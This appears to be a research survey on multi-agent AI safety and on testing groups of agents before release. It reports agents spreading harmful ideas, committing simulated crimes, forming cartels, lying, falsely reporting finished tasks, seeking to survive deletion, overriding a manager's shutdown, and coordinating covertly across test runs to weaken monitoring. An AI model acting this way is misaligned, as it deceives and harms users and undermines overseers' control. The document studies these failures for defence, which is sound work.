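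Harmless ideas spread among agents running almost all the models. The idea of AI supremacy spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Gemini agents that adopted this idea abandoned their work and often plotted against agents that had not. More dangerous acts were rare, but in one of 20 trials the Gemini agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which had to pass them on to the rest.

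A second experiment tested whether an idea could travel further. Agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in files. If each meeting passes on the idea with probability p, the idea keeps spreading when each agent that has picked it up meets more than 1/p others. If p is one in five, that means more than five others. Some ideas lasted for ten steps, but many changed along the way; one call for AI supremacy became a suggestion to write monitoring scripts while idle.

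Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity, and concluded that the risk was real but currently limited. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agrees that the spread looks easy to mitigate at present, but adds that this may partly be because the ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate. The July agents were reading practical advice from others stuck on the same task. A warning about strange ideas that come with requests to pass them on might not have made them suspicious of that advice.

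Other studies suggest that some kinds of spread are harder to stop. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at agents that leave harmful goals in memory for later agents to inherit. This happened with every frontier model tested, and in 18% of runs even when the first agent had harmful values but no instruction to spread them. When a Claude Opus model checked the memory, the rate fell from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory altogether still left a rate of 11%, because agents passed on the goals through ordinary files. All these experiments began with a misaligned agent, so they measure how well harmful goals persist, not how often they arise.

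*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents playing three-player games drifted towards antisocial behaviour. Repeating their original instructions often made this worse, so developers should not assume that every reminder will work as well as the warning against mind viruses did. *Thought Virus* found that a hidden bias in one of six agents weakened as it passed through the group but did not disappear, and that it could make the other agents less truthful on a standard quiz. Anderson considers spread through such hidden associations much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion.

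### Live trials and simulated towns

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave up some experimental control for realism. In February 2026, the researchers ran six agents on two chat servers. Four agents used the Kimi K2.5 model and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command access to their own virtual machines. For two weeks, twenty researchers both used them normally and tried to break them. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One disabled its own email client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

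Much of *Agents of Chaos* concerns one agent dealing with a person, and humans started most of the agents' actions. The paper's website classes eight of its 16 cases as harmful, four as community cases and four as defensive. Agents passed unsafe practices and defamatory claims to one another, but in one defensive case they coordinated over a suspicious request. *Agents of Chaos* gives no failure rates and argues that a single concrete example is often enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. Such an example is a good reason to fix the vulnerability, but developers can't use it to estimate how often the failure will occur.

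Emergence AI, a New York company, let agents run with much less human direction. In May 2026, it published results from 15-day simulations of five towns, each with ten agents. Four towns each used a single model and the fifth mixed them. Agents had to earn energy to survive. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for some of these crimes, including arson. *Emergence World* reports that Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents none. Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 before their town collapsed after about four days. GPT-5 mini agents committed only two, but failed to look after themselves and died within a week.

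The most relevant result for group behaviour comes from the mixed town, where agents committed 352 crimes. Claude agents committed some of these, although they had committed none in a town of their own. Emergence AI ran each town "several times" but took its figures from one run that it considered representative. It says the overall pattern held in the other runs, but readers cannot tell how much the numbers varied. The company also says it is making no causal claims about the models, yet it concludes from the mixed town that safety is a property of the ecosystem rather than of a model.

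Emergence AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Verdict reports that the company builds agents and systems for coordinating them, and that its chief executive, Satya Nitta, argues that safeguards inside models will never be enough. He recommends a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to keep a system within stated limits. None of the five towns had such a layer, so the experiment provides no evidence that it works. The company's paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), does release the prompts and logs, so other researchers can check the results.

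The second study, which the company released in September, used newer models and staged attacks on the towns. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban* (2026) describes seven towns that each used a single model and an eighth that used a mixture of models. The researchers sent phishing messages on day 4 and a false notice on day 10 that lawmakers planned to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On day 13 they offered a tool for reading other agents' private diaries. Barkley's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026) reports that agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent and looked for ways to survive deletion. Barkley counts seven towns, probably leaving out the mixed one, while Angelo's *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (2026) counts eight.

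Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports the company's most striking claim, that more advanced models behaved less predictably and developed the most opaque ways of communicating. The claim is based on a comparison of one town per model, with no mention of repeat runs, and Nitta's team judged which models were most advanced. Some of the reported behaviour was also a response to the attacks, so it shows how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation rather than what they would have done if left alone.

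### Common patterns, newer models and who ran the tests

The most widespread finding is that agents change their behaviour in response to their peers. GPT-5.6 Luna agents copied a partner that broke the rules, agents in three-player games became more antisocial, and Claude agents began committing crimes in Emergence AI's mixed town. Each result has a weakness. The first experiment set an impossible rule, the second used an artificial game, and the third produced figures from a single run. Because these weaknesses differ, no single design flaw is likely to explain all three results. Groups also failed to act on what some of their members knew. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, agents ignored teammates that raised concerns, and in Anthropic's groups of four, decisive facts did not change the vote. Both results come mainly from Claude models.

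Newer Claude models usually did better. They settled more disputes by truce, detected more lies and closed most of the gap between teams and single agents in two of the three settings that Shen and colleagues compared. But in the groups of four, only Mythos 5 did well, so a developer using another Claude model cannot count on the same improvement. Mythos models also sometimes locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concludes that making individual agents more intelligent or better behaved does not automatically make them coordinate. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, harmful goals also passed to successors that were more capable and had more safety training.

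Anthropic had an unusually large part in producing this evidence, since it ran the August experiments and its staff helped write both the study of teams and the study of mind viruses. Other laboratories have also begun to study groups of agents. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 maths problems and a shared bulletin board. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, but the newsletter's headline calls them "cheating math agents".

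The studies that cover several model families show that some failures depend heavily on the model. In the mind-virus experiments, the idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini agents but not among the Claude or GPT agents tested. In the comparison of teams with single agents, the consistent gap appeared with Claude models but not GPT models. So a model family that resists one group failure may still be prone to another.

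## Arguments for and against changing release practice

The case for letting this evidence affect a release has three premises: a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe on its own, releasing a product puts its agents into groups, and a release decision should rest on the harm expected in actual use. If all three hold, a developer that tests its agents only one at a time lacks some of the information it needs for that decision. The premises do not establish that the developer should refuse the release, or even that a group test would be worth running.

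### Safe agents and safe groups

Anderson, the research strategist of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that combining safe agents often doesn't produce a safe group. A group can lack a safety property that every member has, and it can have a dangerous ability that no member has. He also argues that current evaluations miss both problems. One of his examples is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group got past Anthropic's safeguards by having Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other Claude agents. Humans planned this attack, but it shows that each part of a task can pass a check even when the whole task is harmful.

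The same thing can happen in theory without anyone planning it. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) studied corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. They started from an older model of a single agent, which can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human who knows whether the action would do good. If the agent is unsure and trusts the human to choose well, it loses nothing by waiting. If it thinks the human sometimes makes mistakes, waiting carries the risk that the human might block a good action.

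Such an agent waits only if it is unsure enough. Suppose its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. The agent waits when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). If σ and β both equal 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts when μ is higher, and switches itself off when μ is lower.

The paper's main example has two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so the total profit is 40% of what the first would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would. The agents then reason as follows:

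1. If agent 2 has scrapped its campaign, agent 1 expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. Agent 2 would do the same in its place. Tested alone, both accept the manager's authority.
2. If agent 2 launches and agent 1 waits, the manager can run both campaigns or only agent 2's, which agent 1 expects to lose money. The manager might choose badly. Agent 1 expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching, so it launches.
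3. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 still expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39).
4. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did. But it can work out that agent 1 will launch, and in that case it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting. So it launches too.

Both agents override the manager, even though each would expect a better result if both waited (0.39 and 0.40) than if both launched (−0.10 and 0.10). The example does not depend on the figure of 0.48 being close to the limit of 0.5. By the same formula, launching together is a stable outcome for any expected gain above 0.3 and up to 0.5, provided the other campaign has a matching expected loss.

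The problem disappears if the two profits add up. The other campaign then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so the agent chooses as it would alone. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents, but it may not hold if the total differs even slightly from a simple sum. Suppose running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign values launching at 0.55. This is over the limit, so the agent stops waiting.

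The proof applies to idealised agents that decide at the same moment, cannot communicate and calculate expected values exactly, which language models may not do. Communication might help agents agree to wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues described two countries' cyber-defence agents that each received a payoff of 6 if both waited and 3 if both acted. Both outcomes were stable, so the result depended on what each agent expected the other to do.

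For a developer, the most important assumption is that an agent can override the manager's switch. An agent cannot do this if the advertising software refuses to launch a campaign without the manager's approval, so the result is a good reason to enforce approval outside the agent. It is also a reason not to assume that two agents will wait for approval just because one agent would.

Groups can also be less reliable than expected when their members make the same mistakes. Suppose two agents check a third agent's code and each misses 10% of faults. Only 1% of faults get past both if the agents miss them independently, but 10% do if the agents share a model and miss the same ones, which makes the second checker useless. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents sharing a model may fail together, but says that measuring the correlation does not tell developers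 what reliability they can certify. Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family.

Some people deny that the group mattered in July. A comment in the online discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, which predates METR's report, argued that each agent cared more about its goal than about the law or the damage. The behaviour of the agent that had doubts but resumed when a peer posted GO is evidence against this. But Anderson accepts part of the argument. Agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it led good ones to misbehave. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by assigning the agents to teams. The older Claude model they tested still behaved less ethically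 in a team than alone. So agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group, although nobody knows how often this happens.

### Where agents meet

Some agent products are designed as groups, and others join groups once they are in use. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, expect these groups to include some agents that nobody has tried to align. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and bring home the only catch. Fewer boats may turn back the next time. Bariach and Law conclude that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned as a whole, and that shaping how agents interact deserves as much investment as aligning each family of models.

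The story gives a developer only limited reason to delay a release, because withholding one careful agent would not change what the others do. It better supports setting shared rules and testing how a product copes with agents that break them.

Products also differ in how much contact they have with other agents. An agent that summarises its user's files and cannot send messages will interact with few others, while a coding agent that can write to a shared repository may interact with hundreds. Developers set these permissions, so they partly decide whether their agents join a group.

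Groups of agents also form before release. The July agents met in an internal test, so a stricter rule for releasing products would not have prevented the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside investigators of the incident, considers it more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. Later models could then join the group and weaken the company's monitoring. If she is right, the urgent changes are to how AI companies train, test and use agents internally, which rules about product releases would not cover.

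David Krueger, whose organisation Evitable advocates a moratorium on AI development, compared the July test to taking the handcuffs off a group of prisoners. He accepts that the systems would normally have guardrails, CBS News reports. His analogy shows why it is worth knowing what agents do without guardrails, but a developer also needs to know how well the guardrails work in normal use. Justifying a moratorium would require further claims, such as that developers cannot be relied on to keep safeguards in place.

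Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, proposes a narrower ban that would outlaw large swarms but allow small groups, because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. This number is his judgement rather than a measurement. A limit of ten would reduce the damage a group could do but would not eliminate group failures, which Shen and colleagues found in teams as small as three. A ban would also rule out some useful work. Davenport's own example of a large swarm is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI put to work on a long-standing mathematics problem.

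### Expected harm and the burden of proof

Most people would agree that expected harm should matter to a release, but they disagree about who must prove it and how strong the evidence must be. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, had criticised a new OpenAI post on safety. He thought it subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

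Under that standard, evidence about groups would almost never count, because nobody can have incontrovertible evidence about a group that has not yet formed. If developers had to prove that every possible group was safe, they could never release anything. Estimating expected harm avoids both extremes, as long as the estimate is for the actual product, with its safeguards, permissions and likely number of copies. The July test exaggerated a product's risk because it removed safeguards, and testing one agent alone can understate the risk because it leaves out the other agents.

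### Objections and replies

The best-supported objection to changing release practice is that weakened safeguards and a badly designed test caused the July attack, so the remedy is better isolation and training. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

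These measures could prevent much of what happened, but the developer still has to check before release that they work when an agent interacts with other agents. Training can also replace one group failure with another. According to Anderson, Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. Better training solved the problem, but finding it took a test with several agents.

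OpenAI has an interest in how people interpret the incident. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His criticism is a reason for independent checks of the company's claims about how dangerous its models are and how strong its safeguards are.

Other sceptics dispute that the agents went rogue. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that a person whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plan makes sense, while a language model can only extend the plot its context has started. They see the July attack as a sign of the models' limited general intelligence, though they accept that AI still poses risks. Even if they are right, groups of agents would still pose a danger, because an agent that extends whatever plot it finds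 would also extend one that other agents had written into its context.

OpenAI also argues that communication between agents "is not problematic behavior on its own". CBS News gives the example of hospital agents that retrieve patient records and coordinate admissions. OpenAI is right that communication alone is no reason to hold back a product. A developer should ask whether it can see the channel and whether the agents are still working on what their users asked for. But OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised contact in July grew out of training agents to work together. If so, developers that train agents to cooperate should also test them for unauthorised contact.

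A developer might argue that only real use reveals group effects, because no laboratory contains its actual customers and their suppliers' agents. This is true of some effects, but developers can test agents in real use before a commercial release. In their live trial, Shapira and colleagues saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another without exposing any customers. Many other failures need only two agents to occur. Such trials are worth running even though they miss some faults, and those faults are a reason to release in stages afterwards.

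Delaying a release also leaves users without a useful product, and rivals may release theirs anyway. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that human oversight can be expensive and can undermine the autonomy that makes agents valuable.

How much rivals' releases weaken the case for holding back a product depends on the harm. If anyone can soon download a model that is equally good at hacking, holding back one product does little more than give defenders some time. But if copies of a company's own agent are likely to damage its customers' shared files, a rival's release doesn't reduce that damage. As open models spread, a product will also encounter more agents with weak safeguards, so testing it against hostile agents becomes more useful.

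The experts CBS News interviewed disagree about how well people can control groups of AI agents. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity professionals, is confident that people can keep control, and would look at who has access to the technology and what they do with it. Matt Chessen of the research organisation RAND thinks that swarms have already exceeded people's ability to monitor and supervise them. Lee's approach still involves limits on a release, since deciding who has access is part of releasing a product.

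A final argument against change is that the possibility of surprise could be used to block any release, because no test can rule out a group doing something nobody has thought of. This is a good objection to concerns based only on the unknown. It is weaker against a specific concern, such as agents obeying strangers' instructions, when there is evidence for the concern and a test that could detect the behaviour.

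### The cost of delay

In a simple calculation, such a test is worth a delay when p × d × H is greater than C. Here, p is the chance that the product has a serious fault that appears only in groups, and d is the chance that the test finds the fault and the developer fixes it. H is the harm that the fault would otherwise do, including to outsiders, and C is the loss from the delay, including the benefits that users forgo.

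If p is 2%, d is 30%, H is $50 million and C is $200,000, the test prevents an expected $300,000 of harm. This is more than C, so the test is worth the delay. The developer does not need to know p exactly, because with the other figures fixed, the test is worth the delay if p is above about 1.3%.

All the figures in this table are illustrative. Each row after the first changes one or two of them.

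| Case | p | d | H | C | p × d × H | Worth the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2% | 30% | $50 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Safeguards make the fault 100 times less likely | 0.02% | 30% | $50 million | $200,000 | $3,000 | No |
| The test rarely finds the fault | 2% | 5% | $50 million | $200,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Delay loses customers to a rival | 2% | 30% | $50 million | $1 million | $300,000 | No |
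| The fault is 100 times less likely but does 100 times the harm | 0.02% | 30% | $5 billion | $200,000 | $300,000 | Yes |

Each argument is about one of these inputs. People who blame the July test set-up argue that p is low for a real product. The claim that only real use reveals group effects implies that d is low. The argument about lost benefits concerns C. The argument about rivals can also lower H, because H should include only harm that the release adds. Cotra and Krueger have a very large H in mind.

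For most products, the dispute is mainly about p. A developer can estimate C from its own plans and limit H through permissions. Raising d from 30% to 100% would multiply the benefit by only about three, but estimates of p could easily differ by a factor of 100. OpenAI's preliminary result for its commercial safeguards suggests a low p, but it comes from a single hacking test. Nobody has published a good estimate of how often group faults survive the safeguards of an ordinary product.

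A catastrophic H can justify a test even if p is tiny, but only if the test could prevent the catastrophe. If the danger comes from agents inside the AI company, as Cotra fears, d is close to zero for a product test. The same is true for surprises that no known test could find. Delaying a release to look for them gains nothing, though the developer can still reduce H by limiting the agents' permissions or the number of copies. C can be small if the group test runs alongside other checks the developer must complete anyway, because the test then adds little more than computing and staff time.

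### Which findings bear on which decisions

Even when a group test is worthwhile, how its results affect a release should depend on the kind of problem it finds. Poor coordination is usually a quality problem. If four agents fail to share what they know, as most of Anthropic's groups did, the developer can improve the product, replace the group with one agent, or let customers decide whether it is worth the price. Poor coordination becomes a safety problem when the task is dangerous. If agents handling hospital admissions lost information, someone could be injured, so the developer might release the product but exclude that use.

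Developers could reduce conflict and collusion between agents by limiting what the agents are permitted to do. Anthropic's programming agents could sabotage one another because they had administrator rights, which most coding products don't need. Removing a private channel would stop sellers' agents from making explicit deals. But the agents in Anthropic's market also matched prices through a public list, so a developer might have to limit the prices agents can set or require a person to approve those prices.

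Approval also has limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the volume of agents' activity tires human overseers and leads them to trust the system too readily, and that reasoning spread over many handoffs is hard to follow. It recommends controls that do not depend on someone reading every message. Shutting down an orchestrator should also shut down its subagents, agents should switch themselves off after a set time if they lose their orchestrator, and the platform should cap how many subagents run at once. Developers can require these controls before release.

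If a group of agents can carry out an attack that a single agent cannot, the developer should compare the group's ability with its capability thresholds. The evidence that working together makes agents more capable is mixed. Anderson notes that Anthropic's swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents did for the same amount of text processed. He argues that having more agents helps more in real attacks, because attackers can do more before defenders respond and one agent's discovery can direct another's search. Comparing groups and single agents with equal computing shows whether coordination itself helps. To apply a threshold, the developer also needs to know what a group can do with as much computing as a customer can buy, even if the extra ability comes only from the extra computing.

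Misbehaviour that spreads between agents may be a reason not to release a product at all, because limits on one agent may not contain it and copies of one model are likely to have the same weakness. Anderson warns that a single feature of a shared environment, such as a popular website, could make many agents misbehave at once. The developer should first find out whether it can stop the spread. A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost completely stopped the mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, so a product with only that weakness could be released with the warning included. The harmful goals in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* were harder to stop. The developer should not release the product if a serious fault keeps spreading with all safeguards on and there is no way to separate the agents from one another.

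## Testing a group of agents before release

A developer has to run several agents together to learn before release whether a fault spreads in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, advises companies to test for behaviour that arises between agents even if each agent has passed its own tests. No standard procedure exists yet, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) offer methods that developers can adapt in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute. The report assumes that one organisation controls every agent, so its methods suit agents working together inside one product better than agents from rival products interacting in a market.

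### Building the settings

The first step is to list the settings where the product will encounter other agents. For example, a coding agent that can start subagents and write to shared repositories will encounter its own subagents, copies of itself that other customers run, and agents from other developers. To build the list, the developer can go through the agent's tools and ask who else reads what the agent writes with each one, and who else writes what the agent reads. The list would have included OpenAI's package service, although nobody had built it for sending messages.

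The developer then builds these settings as simulations, in which real agents act in a virtual environment. Reid and colleagues rely mainly on simulation before release because an agent's decisions depend on everything it has read, including messages from other agents. An agent may behave quite differently after several rounds of contact, and separate test questions would not show this.

Test runs need to be long for the same reason. A three-hour test in July would have recorded a busy message board but not the attack on Hugging Face, which began more than two days later.

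The agents also need shared files and, if the product has it, memory that lasts between sessions. Agents can pass on harmful goals through ordinary files, so a test that wipes everything after each task would miss one way these goals can spread in real use.

Some of the agents in a test should run on other developers' models, because group failures vary between model families. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that commercial sensitivities can make it hard to test products from different developers together. A developer can often buy access to a rival's model but has to guess what instructions the rival's product gives it. Such a test also goes out of date quickly as new models come out. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November.

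Some of the test tasks should be impossible, because the July agents turned to their message board when they were stuck. The agents being tested should have the same options for getting unstuck as in the product, such as asking the user. An agent passes if it stops and reports that it is stuck.

Reid and colleagues advise developers to test agents exactly as customers will use them, since a new tool or a differently worded prompt effectively makes a different agent. They also suggest rewording the prompts without changing the meaning, to see whether the group still behaves the same way. If it doesn't, a test that finds no problems is weak evidence of how the group will behave for customers who write their own prompts. Varying the number of agents can reveal a size at which behaviour changes abruptly.

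Rare failures may never appear in normal runs, no matter how often the developer repeats them. Testers can try to provoke these failures by cutting a communication channel, giving two agents contradictory goals, withholding a key fact from one agent or adding an agent that malfunctions. Reid and colleagues recommend that these testers either be independent of the development team, which has a deadline to meet, or have incentives that reward finding faults.

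### Comparing the group with agents working alone

Developers should compare group test results with a single-agent baseline, because some failures would occur without any interaction. Suppose one agent in 50 tries to break out of its test environment when it works alone. If 50 such agents ran together without influencing one another, about 64% of runs would still contain at least one attempt. A developer that saw attempts in 64% of its group runs would have a serious fault to fix, but no evidence that interaction between the agents caused it.

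For tests of ability, the baseline also has to use the same total computing budget as the group, or the group may do better only because it had more computing. Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities illustrates how much the choice of baseline matters. The company gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview the same instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. It asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's finds. A separate agent decided which finds were new and valid. The baseline was a set of independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

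The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

| Comparison | Group | Independent agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 | 12.7 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Flaws in the core directories per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the group's finds lay elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic calls the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The table's figure of 4.9 is a rough calculation that counts all 27 million of the group's tokens, including those used elsewhere, so it understates how productive the group was in the core directories. On the other side, 21 is a small number of finds, and even if each was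 independent of the rest, the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million tokens.

The total of 266 matters for a capability threshold, while the rate in the same directories matters for judging whether coordination makes agents better at this work. The evidence of a difference in that rate is weak.

Even that comparison cannot separate the effect of the forum from the effect of letting agents choose where to search, because the experiment changed both. The group's agents may have chosen well because they shared what they learnt, but independent agents might have made the same choices if Anthropic had let them. A better baseline would give 45 agents the same instructions, the same 27 million tokens and all of the code, but no forum.

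Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The independent agents found nine flaws that the group missed, although the group used about four times as many tokens. Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other, and predicts that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually outdo uncoordinated search. The small overlap is a reason for developers to use both methods when checking their own code. It also suggests that testing only groups for dangerous abilities can miss things that separate agents would find.

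### Scoring the group and its members

The developer should score both the outcome for the group and the conduct of each agent, because one can be acceptable when the other is not. When Anthropic's groups of four agents voted for the wrong option, no agent had broken a rule. In the Stanford and Georgia Tech experiment, most of the work was correct even though the agents broke the rule on checking it.

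Reid and colleagues suggest different measures for different failures. To see how errors spread, they imagine a simulated supply chain in which testers plant one misread figure in a sales forecast. The testers then add up the resulting cost of unneeded materials, overtime and shipping, and time how long a human manager takes to trace the loss to the figure. Each agent might process its input correctly, so only the total shows how much damage one error can do.

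To measure correlated failure, testers can show several fraud-detection agents the same new kinds of fraud and count how often all of them miss the same case. To measure conformity, they can ask an agent factual questions, repeat the questions with invented answers from its peers, and count how often it abandons a correct answer. This test needs only one agent and a script, so a developer can run it thousands of times. To measure how well agents understand one another, testers can have each agent predict what the others will do next and compare the predictions with what they do.

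Long group runs produce more text than people can read, so developers often use another model as a judge. Reid and colleagues advise checking the judge against human ratings of a sample from the same system, and repeating the check whenever the tasks, the connections between agents or the models change. They also warn that an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what produced its behaviour. Developers should therefore base scores mainly on actions, such as the files an agent changed and the credentials it used.

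### Repeating whole group runs

One clean run is weak evidence, because the same agents in the same setting can behave differently the next time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 60 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 clean runs. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a ten-run test has about a 60% chance of missing it.

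Repeating large tests is expensive but often affordable. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. If all the tokens were output, 60 runs as large as Anthropic's vulnerability search would cost about $65,000, and 300 runs would cost about $324,000. A developer can save money by using small groups to test for failures that need only two or three agents, and keeping the large runs for failures that depend on group size.

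Runs are a better unit to count than agents, even though a single run may contain dozens of agents, because agents in a group read the same messages, copy one another and react to the same events. If one agent posts a way round a restriction and another then uses it, the second agent adds little evidence about how often agents find such routes.

If N agents work in groups of m, the standard formula for clustered data gives the effective number of independent observations as N / (1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation between agents in the same group. The correlation is 0 if agents in the same group are no more alike than agents from different groups, and 1 if all members of a group always do the same thing. With 1,000 agents in groups of 50 and r = 0.2, the effective number is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93.

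If none of the 1,000 agents misbehaved, a developer that treated them as independent would put the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour per agent at 0.3%. With 93 effective observations, the bound is roughly 3%. Adding groups helps more than enlarging them. Making each of the 20 groups ten times as large would add 9,000 agents but raise the effective number only to about 99. Adding ten more groups of 50 would add only 500 agents and raise it to about 139.

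The developer doesn't know r in advance and has to estimate it from early runs. When behaviour spreads quickly through a group, r may be close to 1, and the 1,000 agents then provide little more than 20 independent observations. For an outcome that belongs to the whole group, such as a joint attack, each run always provides one observation.

The formula also assumes that the groups do not affect one another. Anderson reports that Claude Mythos 5 agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. If that happens, separate runs are not independent. The developer should also spread the runs over several environments, because 60 runs in one simulated repository provide more evidence about that repository than about the product.

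### Fixing the failing result in advance

Before the first run, the developer should write down which results will count as failures and how each will change the release. Otherwise, the team can dismiss almost any strange result as a quirk of the simulation, especially if it is about to miss its launch date. For the coding agent, the rule might be that if any agent uses another's credentials, the product will not get write access to shared repositories until the developer has fixed the fault. If the group of agents merely does worse than the single-agent baseline, the developer might sell a single agent instead.

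A rule that requires 60 runs without a failure will hold back a product with a true failure rate of 1% about 45% of the time. Whether that is too strict depends on the harm a failure could cause. A developer that allows one failure needs about 95 runs to reach the same 5% upper bound on the failure rate. It has to choose between these rules before testing, because a developer that keeps starting again until it gets 60 clean runs will eventually pass almost any product. After a fix, however, it does need a new set of runs, because the agents have changed.

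Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the observed failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and real use, with a larger factor when the simulation is less well validated. This gives zero if the developer observed no failures, so it is safer to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. With 60 clean runs, the upper bound is about 5%, so a developer using a factor of 2 would plan for a failure rate of up to 10%. The choice of factor is a matter of judgement, which is another reason to make it before anyone has seen the results.

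### Group tests in system cards

Developers have published few group tests of this kind. In August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent tests in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena, where an earlier Claude model had formed illegal cartels, and some basic ability tests for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares teams with single agents on two tasks. In BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure information on the web, a team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. The team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. In ProgramBench, which involves rebuilding a program from its compiled version and documentation, a team of five reached an average score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed.

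Anthropic counted the tokens of every agent in a team, as a fair baseline requires. It attributes the gain in speed on ProgramBench to working in parallel and using more tokens. Each agent had a limit of 1 million tokens, so a team of five could use up to five times as many as the single agent. The card therefore also plots scores against total tokens, which lets readers compare a team and a single agent at the same number of tokens.

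These tests measure ability and speed. Anthropic ran them on a pre-release configuration without its safeguard classifiers, and says the results are useful for comparing set-ups but not as absolute scores. The card has no section on whether teams break rules, spread bad behaviour or collude. A customer can learn from the card that a team of Opus 5 agents is faster than one agent, but not whether it behaves as well.

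Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to testing conduct. It builds on Vending-Bench 2, which the company Andon Labs developed, according to TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article. In Vending-Bench 2, each model gets $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business, and its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models compete in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

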